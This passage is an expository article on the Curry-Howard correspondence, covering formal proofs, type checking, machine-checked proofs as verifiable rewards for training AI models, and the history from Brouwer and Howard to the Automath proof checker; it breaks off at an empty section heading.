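# The Curry-Howard correspondence and machine-checked proofs as a training reward

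## What a formal proof, a type and a reward are

The Curry-Howard correspondence matches each proposition in logic to a type in programming, and each proof of the proposition to a program of that type. *Propositions as Types*, a survey article, describes the match as seeming at first like a coincidence, "almost a pun", and lists programming languages and proof assistants that it inspired. A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write proofs that a machine checks. Two of them, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), store each proof as a program of the matching type. AI developers now also use proof assistants to train models. They have a model attempt a proof, run the checker on it, and train the model on the result, much as they train models to write programs by running software tests on the code.

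### Statements and formal proofs

A proposition is a statement that somebody could prove or refute. "1 + 1 = 2" and "1 + 1 = 3" are both propositions. A proof is a separate object, an argument that establishes the proposition. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, takes a few seconds to understand, but nobody has proved it.

For 1 + 1 = 2 the proof is short. The mathematician Thomas Hales, in *Formal Proof* (2008), writes S(n) for the successor of n, the number that comes right after it. By definition 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1). Addition has two defining rules: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). The proof is then a chain of equations:

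```
1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2
```

Each step uses only a definition or a rule for addition, without assuming that 1 + 1 is 2. The first step replaces the second 1 with its definition. The next uses the rule for adding a successor, the third uses the rule for adding 0, and the last replaces S(1) with its name, 2.

A proof becomes formal when its author writes it in a precise artificial language that admits only a fixed repertoire of steps. That is the definition that John Harrison, in *Formal Proof* (2008), gives, and his sample step is modus ponens: from p, and from "p implies q", conclude q. Here is a small formal proof that uses nothing else:

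```
1.  p          given
2.  p ⇒ q      given
3.  q ⇒ r      given
4.  q          from 1 and 2
5.  r          from 4 and 3
```

A program checks line 4 by comparing symbols. It confirms that line 2 consists of line 1, then an arrow, then line 4. The program needs no information about what p and q stand for. If an author had q and "p ⇒ q" and wrote down p, a common mistake in everyday reasoning, the comparison would fail and the program would reject the line.

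Unlike formal proofs, ordinary mathematical proofs leave out routine steps and rely on the reader to fill them in, which mostly works. Hales points to Euclid's first proposition, the construction of an equilateral triangle, where Euclid assumes that two circles cross if each passes through the other's center. The circles do cross, but Euclid's axioms do not justify the step, so a checker limited to those axioms would have rejected the proof at that step.

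Writing mathematics formally makes it longer. Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians, wrote a systematic treatise on their subject, and Hales cites a calculation that the number 1 takes over 4 trillion symbols to write out in the basic symbols of their foundations. Modern systems need far fewer symbols, but any nontrivial proof still contains so many inferences that people leave the checking to a computer.

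### Types and type checking

A type classifies expressions and determines how they can be combined. In Hales's example, 3 is an integer and [1.0; 2.0; 3.0] is an array of decimal numbers, so a program that tries to add them will not compile. Mathematicians follow such rules without writing them down. They don't ask for the union of the cosine function and the number e, although the usual set theory permits it. A computer lacks the common sense to avoid such combinations, so types rule them out.

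The Lean textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, writes an expression's type after a colon, as in `2 : Nat`, where `Nat` is the type of natural numbers. An arrow forms a function type, so `Nat → Nat` is the type of functions from natural numbers to natural numbers. The successor function, `Nat.succ`, has this type. To apply a function, one writes it before its argument, separated by a space, as in `Nat.succ 2`.

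The rule for function application is that if `f` has type `A → B` and `a` has type `A`, then `f a` has type `B`. A type checker applies rules of this kind to an expression from the inside out. In `Nat.succ (Nat.succ 2)`, it finds that the inner part has type `Nat`, which the outer `Nat.succ` requires, so the whole expression also has type `Nat`. In `Nat.succ "two"`, it finds text where the rule requires a number, so it reports an error. It checks both expressions without computing any successors.

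The type `Nat → Nat` doesn't distinguish between the function that adds 1, the one that adds 5, and the one that ignores its input and returns 0. If a programmer means to add 1 but types 5, the type checker won't report an error. To serve as a mathematical statement, a type has to be much more specific.

### Functions and substitution

Lean's notation for functions comes from the lambda calculus, a minimal language that has only variables, function abstraction and function application. Abstraction turns an expression into a function. For example, it turns `x + 1` into `fun x => x + 1`, a function that adds 1 to its input and needs no name. The variable's name doesn't matter, so `fun y => y + 1` is the same function. The types of the variable and the expression determine the function's type. If `x` and `x + 1` both have type `Nat`, then `fun x => x + 1` has type `Nat → Nat`.

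Application puts a function next to an argument, and computation consists of substituting the argument for the variable:

```
(fun x => x + 1) 3   →   3 + 1   →   4
```

The first arrow is the substitution: 3 has taken the place of x, and the `fun x =>` has gone. The second is ordinary arithmetic. Functions can also take other functions as arguments, and the same step handles them. Write `inc` for `fun x => x + 1`. Then:

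```
(fun f => f (f 3)) inc   →   inc (inc 3)   →   inc 4   →   5
```

The function on the left has type `(Nat → Nat) → Nat`, since it takes a function on numbers and returns a number. Every expression in the chain has type `Nat`.

Lean has separate commands for finding an expression's type and computing its value. For the expression `(fun x => x) 1`, `#check` reports the type, `Nat`, while `#eval` substitutes 1 for `x` and reports the value, 1.

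### Checking a proof and finding one

The introduction to Lean's textbook explains that a computer can help find a proof of a theorem or verify an existing one. Verifying is routine, because a program checks each step against the rules. For a proof like the five lines above, the work grows with the proof's length, however hard the proof was to find.

Finding a proof is harder than checking one, and mathematicians can make the difference exact. Harrison writes Proves(m, n) for "m is a valid proof of n". For first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, a program can decide whether this holds for any m and n. But no program can correctly decide for every n whether a proof exists, even with unlimited time and memory. The crudest general method is to list all possible texts and check them one by one. This search eventually finds a proof if n has one, but otherwise it runs forever,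 and there is no general way to tell in advance which will happen. Better programs find many proofs sooner, but none avoids this problem entirely.

Even when a proof exists, blind search is hopeless in practice. An alphabet of 100 symbols allows 10¹⁰⁰ different texts of 50 characters, and few interesting proofs are that short.

A result from July 2026 illustrates the gap between checking a result and finding it. The Jacobian conjecture amounts to the claim that a polynomial map that is reversible near every point is reversible as a whole. The AI system Claude Fable did work that led to a counterexample in three variables. The mathematician Terence Tao writes the map out in three lines in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Confirming this takes only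 arithmetic with fractions, and a brief calculation with derivatives shows that the map is reversible near every point. Finding such a map is much harder. Tao counts about 1,300 coefficients that all have to vanish, against 120 free coefficients in a general polynomial of the same degree, and he thinks brute force is highly unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, give a machine-checked version in the proof assistant Isabelle, dated the same day as the announcement of the counterexample.

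Not every task is easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives Sudoku as an example of a puzzle that is slow to solve and trivial to check, but adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. Wei also observes that preparation can make checking easier, as when a teacher writes an answer key once and then marks any number of papers with it. Similarly, once somebody has written a formal statement in Lean's language, Lean can check any attempted proof of it.

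Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. As evidence, he notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, by his own account, a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so the failures would go largely unrecorded. He is more persuasive about the mechanism, which is that a model gets many corrections in a short time if checks are fast and accurate and many can run at once. Mathematics in ordinary prose is hard to check this way because somebody has to read and judge it. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press notice about Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof, mentions this difficulty as background to the company's decision to train inside Lean.

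### Rewards and unit tests

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, and a program or a person gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes this adjustment as making high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody has to supply a correct answer for the model to copy, so the method can work on problems whose solutions the trainers do not know, as long as they can recognize a solution. When a program computes the score by checking the output, developers call it a verifiable reward. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) gives correct answers and passing code tests as typical sources of such rewards.

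In the simplest arrangement, described in *ReSyn* (2026), the checking program returns 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem and only the third succeeds, giving rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0. A common method, used in *Reward-Aligned Distillation*, subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful one and less likely to produce attempts like the failures. If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the average, so with this method and a yes-or-no reward, the model learns only from problems that it solves some of the time.

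For Lean the reward fits on one line. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) writes it as a function of a statement x and an attempted proof y:

```
R(x, y) = 1 if y proves x, and 0 otherwise
```

The trainers choose x, and the model writes y. A correct proof scores 1, however clumsy it is. Anything else scores 0, including a proof whose only error is in its last step.

Programmers had a comparable device long before anyone trained a model with it. A unit test is a small piece of code that runs part of a program and compares the result with an expected one. The documentation of Python's *unittest*, a testing tool for the programming language Python, defines a test case as a check for a specific response to a particular set of inputs. In Python, a function and a test of it can take two lines:

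```
def inc(x): return x + 1
assert inc(3) == 4
```

The second line runs `inc` on 3 and stops with an error if the result isn't 4. The introductory example in *Get Started*, the guide to another Python testing tool called pytest, uses the same function but expects 5, so the failure report reads "assert 4 == 5". The report shows only that the function's result differs from the expected value. If the programmer wanted to add 1, the function is right and the test is wrong. To turn tests into a reward, a developer runs them on code that a model has written and gives a 1 if they all pass.

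A unit test runs a function on an input, such as 3, and checks the output. Under the Curry-Howard correspondence, a proof is also a program, but checking it means checking its type, and in Lean, finding a type is different from computing a value. In what sense, then, is a proof a program, what (if anything) runs when Lean checks it, and why does the model's text receive a reward of 1? The reward might depend little on the correspondence, since the five-line proof with p, q and r had no types in it, and a program that checked such proofs could assign the same rewards of 1 and 0.

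## How logicians came to read proofs as programs, 1930 to 1969

The five-line proof with p, q and r becomes a program if we treat a proof of "p implies q" as a function from proofs of p to proofs of q. This idea is older than the electronic computer and comes from intuitionism, a philosophy of mathematics that the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer founded in the early 20th century. Intuitionists accept a statement as true only when someone has a construction that establishes it.

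### Proofs as constructions

Arend Heyting, Brouwer's student, worked out in 1930 what this means for logic. To assert p is to claim "It is known how to prove p", in words that a sceptical blog post, *Propositions as types: explained (and debunked)* (2023), quotes from him. To assert "not p" is to claim to know how to reduce p to a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Intuitionistic Logic* finds a version of this view already in Brouwer's writings of 1907 and 1908. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov reached a similar one in 1932 by treating propositions as problems, so that "A and B" is the problem of solving both A and B. Logicians now call the result the Brouwer-Heyting-Kolmogorov interpretation, or BHK. It explains each logical word by describing what a proof has to contain:

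- A proof of "A and B" is a proof of A together with a proof of B.
- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them, with an indication of which.
- A proof of "A implies B" is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- A proof of "not A" is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of a contradiction.
- A proof of "for all x, A(x)" is a method that takes any x and produces a proof of A(x).
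- A proof of "there exists an x with A(x)" is a particular x together with a proof of A(x).

On the BHK reading, a proof that for every number n there exists a prime larger than n has to be a method that takes n and returns both a prime and a proof that the prime is larger than n. In the usual proof, which goes back to Euclid, the method is to multiply all the numbers from 1 to n, add 1, and take the smallest prime factor of the result. For n = 4 this gives 24 + 1 = 25, whose smallest prime factor is 5.

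Other familiar principles fail on this reading, including the law of excluded middle, the rule that "A or not A" holds for every A. Under the clause for "or", a proof of this law would have to be a general method that takes any proposition and returns either a proof or a refutation of it. Nobody has yet proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, for example, so an intuitionist won't assert that it is either true or false. *Intuitionism and Intuitionistic Logic*, an encyclopedia article, points out that the law, read this way, amounts to the mathematician David Hilbert's belief that every mathematical problem has a solution. Kolmogorov formalized part of the logic that remains without excluded middle in 1925, and Heyting formalized all of it in 1930. The correspondence first arose for this intuitionistic logic and was extended to ordinary, classical logic only after 1980.

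BHK is an explanation in words, and a computer could not have checked proofs with it. It leaves "method" undefined, and it is unclear how anyone would confirm that a method works on *every* proof of A, since there may be infinitely many.

### Curry's observation about K and S

The American logician Haskell Curry came to the subject from a different direction. Seldin (2008), in *The Logic of Curry and Church*, relates that when Curry first studied Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* in 1922, he noticed that its rule for substitution was much more complicated than modus ponens. He wanted to break substitution down into simpler steps. This led him in 1926 and 1927 to combinators, functions that do nothing except rearrange, copy or discard their arguments. He then found in a library search that Moses Schönfinkel had published the idea in 1924. Two combinators are enough to define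 all the others:

```
K x y    =  x
S x y z  =  x z (y z)
```

The combinator K takes two arguments and returns the first. The combinator S takes three arguments, applies each of the first two to the third, and then applies the first result to the second.

What types do they have? K takes an `x` of some type `A` and returns a function, which takes a `y` of some type `B` and returns `x`. So K has type `A → (B → A)`. For S, suppose `z` has type `A`. Then `x z` has to be a function, say of type `B → C`, and `y z` has to have type `B`, so that the final result has type `C`. This makes `x` a term of type `A → (B → C)` and `y` a term of type `A → B`. Altogether:

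```
K : A → (B → A)
S : (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
```

If each arrow is read as "implies", K's type becomes "if A, then B implies A", and S's type becomes "if A implies (B implies C), and A implies B, then A implies C". Both were already standard axioms in logic, and together with modus ponens they suffice to prove everything that intuitionistic logic can prove about implication alone. *Propositions as Types* dates Curry's observation to 1934. The version with only K and S must be later because, according to Seldin, Curry preferred a larger set of combinators for years and didn't see how useful S was until 1942.

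Modus ponens also has a counterpart, which is the typing rule for applying a function, with the arrow read as "implies". This rule turns the proof with p, q and r into a program. Let `a` be the given proof of p, `f` the proof of p ⇒ q, and `g` the proof of q ⇒ r. Line 4, which concludes q, is `f a`, and line 5, which concludes r, is `g (f a)`. The faulty inference from q and p ⇒ q to p would require running `f` backwards, which function application does not allow. Applying `f` to a proof of q is a type error, like `Nat.succ "two"`.

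For a complete example, here is a proof that A implies A, from the two axioms and modus ponens. The program for each line is on the right, and D can be any proposition:

```
1. (A → ((D → A) → A)) → ((A → (D → A)) → (A → A))    S
2. A → ((D → A) → A)                                  K
3. (A → (D → A)) → (A → A)       from 1 and 2         S K
4. A → (D → A)                                        K
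5. A → A                         from 3 and 4         S K K
```

Line 1 is the axiom for S, with D → A in place of B and A in place of C. Lines 2 and 4 are both the axiom for K, with D → A in place of B in line 2 and D in place of B in line 4. The other lines use modus ponens, so their programs apply one earlier program to another. The proof as a whole is the program `S K K`, which one can run on an argument `x`:

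```
S K K x  =  K x (K x)  =  x
```

It returns its argument unchanged, as a method for turning proofs of A into proofs of A might be expected to do.

Five lines is long for a proof of "A implies A", and the problem gets worse with bigger proofs. According to the 2023 blog post, translating an ordinary function into combinators can make it exponentially longer, and the same is true of proofs in this style. The correspondence was real, but it linked a proof style hardly anyone would want to use to a programming language with the same drawback.

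### Natural deduction and typed functions

In 1935, the German logician Gerhard Gentzen published a more practical style of proof called natural deduction. In it, one proves "A implies B" as mathematicians usually do, by assuming A and deriving B. The assumption then no longer counts as a premise, and logicians say the proof has discharged it. Proving "A implies A" now takes one assumption and one step.

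Gentzen paired two kinds of rule for each logical word. An introduction rule gives the conditions for asserting a statement formed with that word, and an elimination rule gives what follows from such a statement. For "and", the introduction rule lets one conclude "A and B" from A and B separately, and the elimination rule lets one conclude either part from "A and B". For implication, one introduces "if A then B" by assuming A and deriving B, and the elimination rule is modus ponens. Gentzen thought of the introduction rules as something like definitions of the logical words, and of the elimination rules as consequences of those definitions.

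Alonzo Church, at Princeton, had meanwhile invented the lambda calculus as part of a new foundation for logic, but his students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1934 that the foundation was inconsistent. In 1940 Church published a typed version of the calculus. Besides the rule for applying a function, it has a rule for building one. If `t` has type `B` whenever the variable `x` has type `A`, then `fun x => t` has type `A → B`.

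If we remove the programs from these two rules and keep the types, we get Gentzen's two rules for implication. The variable `x` represents the assumption, and `fun x =>` discharges it. The proof of "A implies A" is `fun x => x`.

In Church's 1940 system, as Seldin describes it, every proposition is a term of a single type, written o, much as 3 is a term of type `Nat`. Church did not treat propositions as types, so having both in the same system evidently did not force anyone to identify them.

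### Howard's manuscript

The logician William Howard combined these ideas. In a letter reprinted in the long version of *Propositions as Types*, he recalls that the logician Georg Kreisel wanted a precise mathematical version of Brouwer's constructions. Howard had not read Brouwer or Heyting, but he understood from Kreisel that a construction of "A implies B" should turn constructions of A into constructions of B. The obvious definition is that F is a construction of "A implies B" if the following holds: *if* a is a construction of A, *then* F a is a construction of B. But this definition is circular, because it uses "if … then" to explain "if … then".

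In the summer of 1966 Howard found a way around the problem. He let the structure of F determine which proposition F is a construction of. Each variable has a type, and each rule for building larger terms fixes the type of the result. One can therefore tell whether F works on all proofs of A by inspecting F, without surveying the proofs. Howard remembered a talk by Curry and saw that the types of the combinators gave him the notation he needed. He then worked out the same idea for lambda terms.

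Howard wrote his notes by hand in January 1969, mainly so that he and the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf would agree on who had discovered what. Photocopies circulated for years before the notes appeared in print in 1980, in a volume for Curry's 80th birthday. In the published version, *The formulae-as-types notion of construction*, Howard (1969) calls his own notion of construction "certainly too crude" for its original purpose.

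The table lists the correspondence in modern notation. A dependent type is a type that mentions a value, such as "proof that n is even", which is a different type for each n. The last column gives the steps for simplifying a proof or, equivalently, running a program.

| Proposition | Type | To prove it (build a term) | To use it | Simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A implies B | function, `A → B` | assume `x : A`, derive `t : B`, form `fun x => t` | from `f : A → B` and `a : A`, get `f a : B` | `(fun x => t) a` becomes `t` with `a` for `x` |
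| A and B | pair, `A × B` | from `a : A` and `b : B`, form `(a, b)` | from `p : A × B`, get `p.1 : A` or `p.2 : B` | `(a, b).1` becomes `a`; `(a, b).2` becomes `b` |
| A or B | tagged union, `A + B` | from `a : A`, form `left a`; from `b : B`, form `right b` | from `u : A + B`, `f : A → C` and `g : B → C`, get `cases u f g : C` | `cases (left a) f g` becomes `f a`; `cases (right b) f g` becomes `g b` |
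| falsity | empty type | no rule | from a term `e` of the empty type, get `absurd e : C`, for any C | none |
| for all n, A(n) | dependent function | for an arbitrary number `n`, derive `t : A(n)`, form `fun n => t` | from such a function `f` and a number `k`, get `f k : A(k)` | `(fun n => t) k` becomes `t` with `k` for `n` |
| there exists an n with A(n) | dependent pair | from a number `k` and `a : A(k)`, form `(k, a)` | from such a pair `p`, get the number `p.1` and `p.2 : A(p.1)` | `(k, a).1` becomes `k`; `(k, a).2` becomes `a` |

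A tagged union holds a value of one of two types with a label for which one it is, so a proof of "A or B" always shows which of the two it proves, as BHK requires. "Not A" has no row of its own because it is the function type from A to the empty type, which has no values. The rule for using the empty type, that anything follows from a contradiction, looks odd as a program because `absurd` takes an argument that nobody can ever supply.

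The rows for "for all" and "there exists" go beyond the type systems of the time. The type `Nat → Nat` cannot distinguish a function that adds 1 from one that adds 5. With dependent types a programmer can ask for more:

```
for all n, there exists an m with m = n + 1
```

A program of this type takes n and returns a number paired with a proof. If the number is n + 1, the proof must show that n + 1 = n + 1, which is easy. If the programmer types n + 5 by mistake, the proof must show that n + 5 = n + 1. No such proof exists, so the program has a type error.

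Howard applied the idea to arithmetic, so in his notes "for all" ranges only over the natural numbers. His basic types are equations, and he has special terms for a few axioms. They include x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1, the two rules behind the earlier proof that 1 + 1 = 2. Mathematical induction also gets a term, which he calls R. To prove A(n) for every n by induction, one needs a proof `b` of A(0) and a method `s` that takes any n and a proof of A(n) and produces a proof of A(n + 1). R combines them:

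```
R 0 b s         →   b
R (n + 1) b s   →   s n (R n b s)
```

Evaluating `R 3 b s` gives a proof of A(3). The expression becomes `s 2 (R 2 b s)` and eventually `s 2 (s 1 (s 0 b))`, which starts from `b`, the proof of A(0), and applies the induction step `s` three times. R is a recursive function, one that calls itself on smaller and smaller numbers. Proof by induction is therefore recursion in the same sense that modus ponens is function application.

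Howard found "there exists" harder to handle and offered two treatments. In the weaker one, one can use a proof of "there exists an n with A(n)" only to reach conclusions that don't mention n. The stronger one, shown in the table, lets one take the number out of the pair directly. But the type of `p.2` is then A(p.1), which mentions the program `p`. Howard's types could mention numbers but not programs of this kind, so he left the fuller theory for later. Martin-Löf, who had heard the idea from Howard at a conference in Buffalo in 1968, developed such a theory in the 1970s.

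### Removing a detour

The proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is short enough to follow through every level of the correspondence. Here it is in natural deduction, with the term for each line on the right:

```
1. A and B                     assumption      z : A × B
2. B                           from 1          z.2 : B
3. A                           from 1          z.1 : A
4. B and A                     from 2 and 3    (z.2, z.1) : B × A
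5. A and B implies B and A     from 1 to 4     fun z => (z.2, z.1) : A × B → B × A
```

Line 1 introduces a variable `z` for the assumed proof of "A and B". Lines 2 and 3 extract the proofs of A and B from it, line 4 pairs them in the opposite order, and line 5 discharges the assumption by turning the term into a function of `z`. The logical result is almost too obvious to need a proof, but read as a program, the proof swaps the two halves of a pair. Given (3, 4), it returns (4, 3).

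Now suppose that somebody already has a proof `a` of A and a proof `b` of B, and wants "B and A". They could simply write `(b, a)`. Instead, they use the theorem they have just proved:

```
6. A              given             a : A
7. B              given             b : B
8. A and B        from 6 and 7      (a, b) : A × B
9. B and A        from 5 and 8      (fun z => (z.2, z.1)) (a, b) : B × A
```

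This proof is correct but roundabout. It introduces an implication in line 5 only to eliminate it in line 9. The Swedish logician Dag Prawitz showed in 1965 how to remove such detours from natural deduction proofs. Whenever an introduction rule comes immediately before the matching elimination rule, one can cut out both. On the terms, his steps are the simplifications in the table:

```
(fun z => (z.2, z.1)) (a, b)   →   ((a, b).2, (a, b).1)   →   (b, a)
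```

The proof used the assumption "A and B" twice, and the first arrow replaces each use with a copy of the proof in line 8. The proof no longer needs the implication, but it now joins A and B and immediately splits them, once to get B and once to get A. The second arrow removes both smaller detours. This leaves the direct proof, which combines `b` and `a`.

A programmer who saw only the terms would describe the same steps as calling the swap function on the pair `(a, b)` and getting back `(b, a)`. This agreement between simplifying a proof and running a program is the deepest level of the correspondence, and a match between formulas and types alone would not have guaranteed it. Howard credits his 1963 conversations with the logician William Tait, who had noticed that simplifying certain terms resembled simplifying the corresponding proofs. Martin-Löf later pointed out to Howard that Prawitz's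 natural deduction gave the best fit.

A proof that is simpler in this sense can be longer. If a proof uses an assumption ten times, removing the detour puts a copy of the assumption's proof in each of those ten places. Mathematicians take such detours on purpose whenever they prove a lemma once and cite it repeatedly, and few would want to read a long proof with every lemma expanded.

### Why falsity has no proof

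Logicians cared about removing detours because they could use it to show that a logic is consistent, meaning that it proves no contradiction. In an inconsistent logic every statement has a proof, which makes proofs worthless. Sørensen and Urzyczyn's *Lectures on the Curry-Howard Isomorphism* equates provability with "inhabitation", so a proposition has a proof if its type has a term. A term is closed if it depends on no unproved assumptions. A logic is consistent if the empty type, which corresponds to a contradiction, has no closed term.

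The argument uses two facts about simplification. A simplification step never changes a term's type, and normalization, the process of simplifying until no step applies, always ends. Suppose there were a closed proof of falsity. Normalizing it would give a closed term of the empty type with no detours left. It remains to check what the outermost part of this term could be.

A closed, fully simplified term of the empty type can't come from an introduction rule, because those rules build only functions, pairs and tagged values. It can't be a variable either, since it is closed, so it must come from an elimination rule, such as applying a function or taking half of a pair. But the rule would then be taking apart a function, pair or tagged value built by an introduction rule, and the term could be simplified further, which contradicts its being fully simplified. The only case left is `absurd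 e`, where `e` is a smaller closed term of the empty type. The same argument applies to `e`, and terms cannot keep getting smaller forever, so there is no closed proof of falsity.

For his system of arithmetic, Howard uses the same strategy to show that two different numbers can never be proved equal. He also mentions that normalization can show other statements to be unprovable, such as Peirce's law, "((A implies B) implies A) implies A", which is true in classical logic. A fully simplified program for it would start with `fun f =>` and then have to return something of type `A`. The only way to get an `A` is to apply `f` to a function of type `A → B`. That function has to return a `B`, but it can use only `f` and a variable of type `A`, neither of which can produce a `B`. So Peirce's law has no proof in intuitionistic logic.

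The guarantee that programs stop is essential. In 1942 Curry published a paradox that shows what can happen without it. In a simplified form, suppose that some proposition X is interchangeable with "X implies Y", where Y is anything at all. Assume X. Then "X implies Y" holds too, so Y follows. This proves "X implies Y" without any assumption, and hence X, and hence Y. As a program, the proof is:

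```
(fun x => x x) (fun x => x x)
```

Simplifying `(λx. x x)(λx. x x)` means replacing each `x` in the body of the left half with the right half, which gives back the same expression. The program therefore runs forever, and it "proves" every proposition Y. Church's types exclude this program because `x` would need both type `X` and type `X → Y`, and in his system no type is equal to a longer type that contains it.

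Most programming languages allow programs that run forever. A function that does nothing except call itself can have type `A → B` for any A and B, so passing an ordinary type checker doesn't make a program a proof. *Propositions as Types* explains that a language designer has to choose between guaranteeing that every program halts and being able to express every computable function. A language for proofs needs the guarantee of halting, or at least some other protection against using functions like the one above as proofs.

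According to Howard, the consistency of his arithmetic follows from normalization by elementary reasoning. But Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that a consistent system of arithmetic of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Any proof that all of Howard's terms can be fully simplified must therefore use a principle that goes beyond his arithmetic, and someone who doubted the arithmetic could doubt that principle too.

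### What a type checker does with a proof

Suppose an author submits `fun z => (z.2, z.1)` as a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A". The type checker records that `z` has type `A × B`, so `z.2` has type `B` and `z.1` has type `A`. The pair therefore has type `B × A`, and the whole function has type `A × B → B × A`. This matches the proposition, so the checker accepts the proof. If the author submits `fun z => z` instead, the checker computes the type `A × B → A × B`, which doesn't match, and rejects the proof.

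The checker does not swap anything in either case, because A and B are placeholders and nobody has supplied a proof of either. Running the program would be a separate step that removes detours from the proof, and the checker accepts proofs with or without detours. The consistency argument requires only that every proof *could* be normalized. A unit test would have to run the function, and a tester who happened to choose the pair (3, 3) would pass `fun z => z` as a correct swap.

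Dependent types complicate this picture because they can contain expressions. A proof of 2 = 2 should presumably also serve as a proof of 1 + 1 = 2, but the two types are different strings of symbols. To treat them as the same type, a checker has to calculate 1 + 1, so it does run some code, though only as much as it needs to compare types.

A program can decide whether a proof is correct without using the correspondence. It could check lines 1 to 5 of the swap proof without the terms on the right, by comparing the propositions with Gentzen's rules, just as it could check the proof with p, q and r. The term `fun z => (z.2, z.1)` records the same derivation more compactly, and the type checker reconstructs the propositions from it. So the correspondence gives a convenient way to store a proof, and it explains what it would mean to run one.

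Howard saw little appeal in mechanical proof checking. The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn had independently discovered that proofs can be terms, and had built a proof-checking system, Automath, on the idea. He sent Howard material about it in the 1970s, but Howard did not reply. Howard recalls in his letter that a program for checking existing proofs "did not appear very interesting". He would have liked a program that found proofs of unproved results.

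## The first proof checkers and their two designs, 1967 to 1989

De Bruijn started thinking about a formal proof checker, which became Automath, around 1967 at Eindhoven in the Netherlands. In 1972 the British computer scientist Robin Milner developed a checker called LCF at Stanford. Its successor in Edinburgh checked proofs without storing them and without treating propositions as types. Rocq, Lean, Isabelle and HOL Light draw on the design of Automath, the Edinburgh checker, or both.

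### Theorems as functions in Automath

De Bruijn wanted a language for mathematics so precise that a computer could check a text without understanding it. *A Survey of the Project Automath* (1980) explains propositions as types through how mathematicians cite theorems. Suppose a theorem holds for every real number x with x > 1. To apply it to a number q, a mathematician names q and refers to a proof that q > 1, since stating that q > 1 isn't enough. So the theorem takes two arguments, a number and a proof, and a machine can check both in the same way, by confirming that q has the type "real number" and the proof has the type "proof of q > 1".

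An Automath text, which de Bruijn called a book, is a list of lines. Each line gives a name to an assumption, a defined expression or an axiom. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, use sets as an example. The book already contains a set S with subsets A, B and C, an assumed proof `u` of A ⊆ B, and an assumed proof `v` of B ⊆ C. It defines A ⊆ B as "for every x in S, x ∈ A implies x ∈ B". The proof that A ⊆ C then takes six lines, shown here with Lean's notation for functions:

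```
context   name   content          type
v         x      (assumption)     S
x         z      (assumption)     x ∈ A
z         d1     u x z            x ∈ B
z         d2     v x d1           x ∈ C
x         d3     fun z => d2      x ∈ A implies x ∈ C
v         d4     fun x => d3      A ⊆ C
```

The context column shows the latest assumption in force, which stands for all the earlier ones as well. The function `u` takes an element `x` and a proof that it belongs to A, and returns a proof that it belongs to B. The function `v` does the same from B to C. The last two lines discharge the assumptions `z` and `x`. Without the abbreviations, the whole proof is `fun x => fun z => v x (u x z)`.

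To accept `d1`, the checker has to treat `u` as a function, although its type is written A ⊆ B, so it replaces A ⊆ B with its definition. De Bruijn called two expressions definitionally equal if unfolding definitions and applying functions to their arguments makes them the same. The checker decides such equalities itself, but any other equation, such as x + y = y + x, needs a proof in the book.

Automath had almost no logic built in. De Bruijn compared it to a big restaurant that serves vegetarian, kosher or whatever else the customer wants. A user who wanted classical logic wrote its rules as axioms in the text to be checked.

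### Landau's textbook, line by line

For a serious test, the group chose Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis* (1930), which builds up the number systems from the natural to the complex numbers in small, even steps. L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated all of it and described the work in *Checking Landau's "Grundlagen" in the Automath System* (1979), the printed version of his 1977 thesis. The last page passed the checker in September 1975. The complete translation had 13,433 lines, and the final run that October took two hours, including 42 minutes of verification.

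The formal version was several times longer than the original, but the exact multiple doesn't mean much because the available figures count different things. Van Benthem Jutting divided the number of expressions stored in the computer by the number of German words, and got 3.8 for chapter 1, 6.4 for chapter 4 and 5.5 for chapter 5. De Bruijn put the general increase in length at a factor of "something like 10 or 20". In *The De Bruijn Factor*, Wiedijk later compared file sizes and found a ratio of 3.9, or 3.7 after compression.

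De Bruijn cared more about whether the ratio stays constant. If it grew with each chapter, nobody would ever formalize advanced mathematics. Van Benthem Jutting's figures support him only loosely, since they rise by about two thirds from chapter 1 to chapter 4 and then fall. Van Benthem Jutting suspects that chapter 4 came out high because of its complicated definitions by cases, and that chapter 1 came out low because it has no calculations. Landau's even style also helped, and a research paper that leaves many steps to the reader would presumably expand more.

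### A checker small enough to inspect

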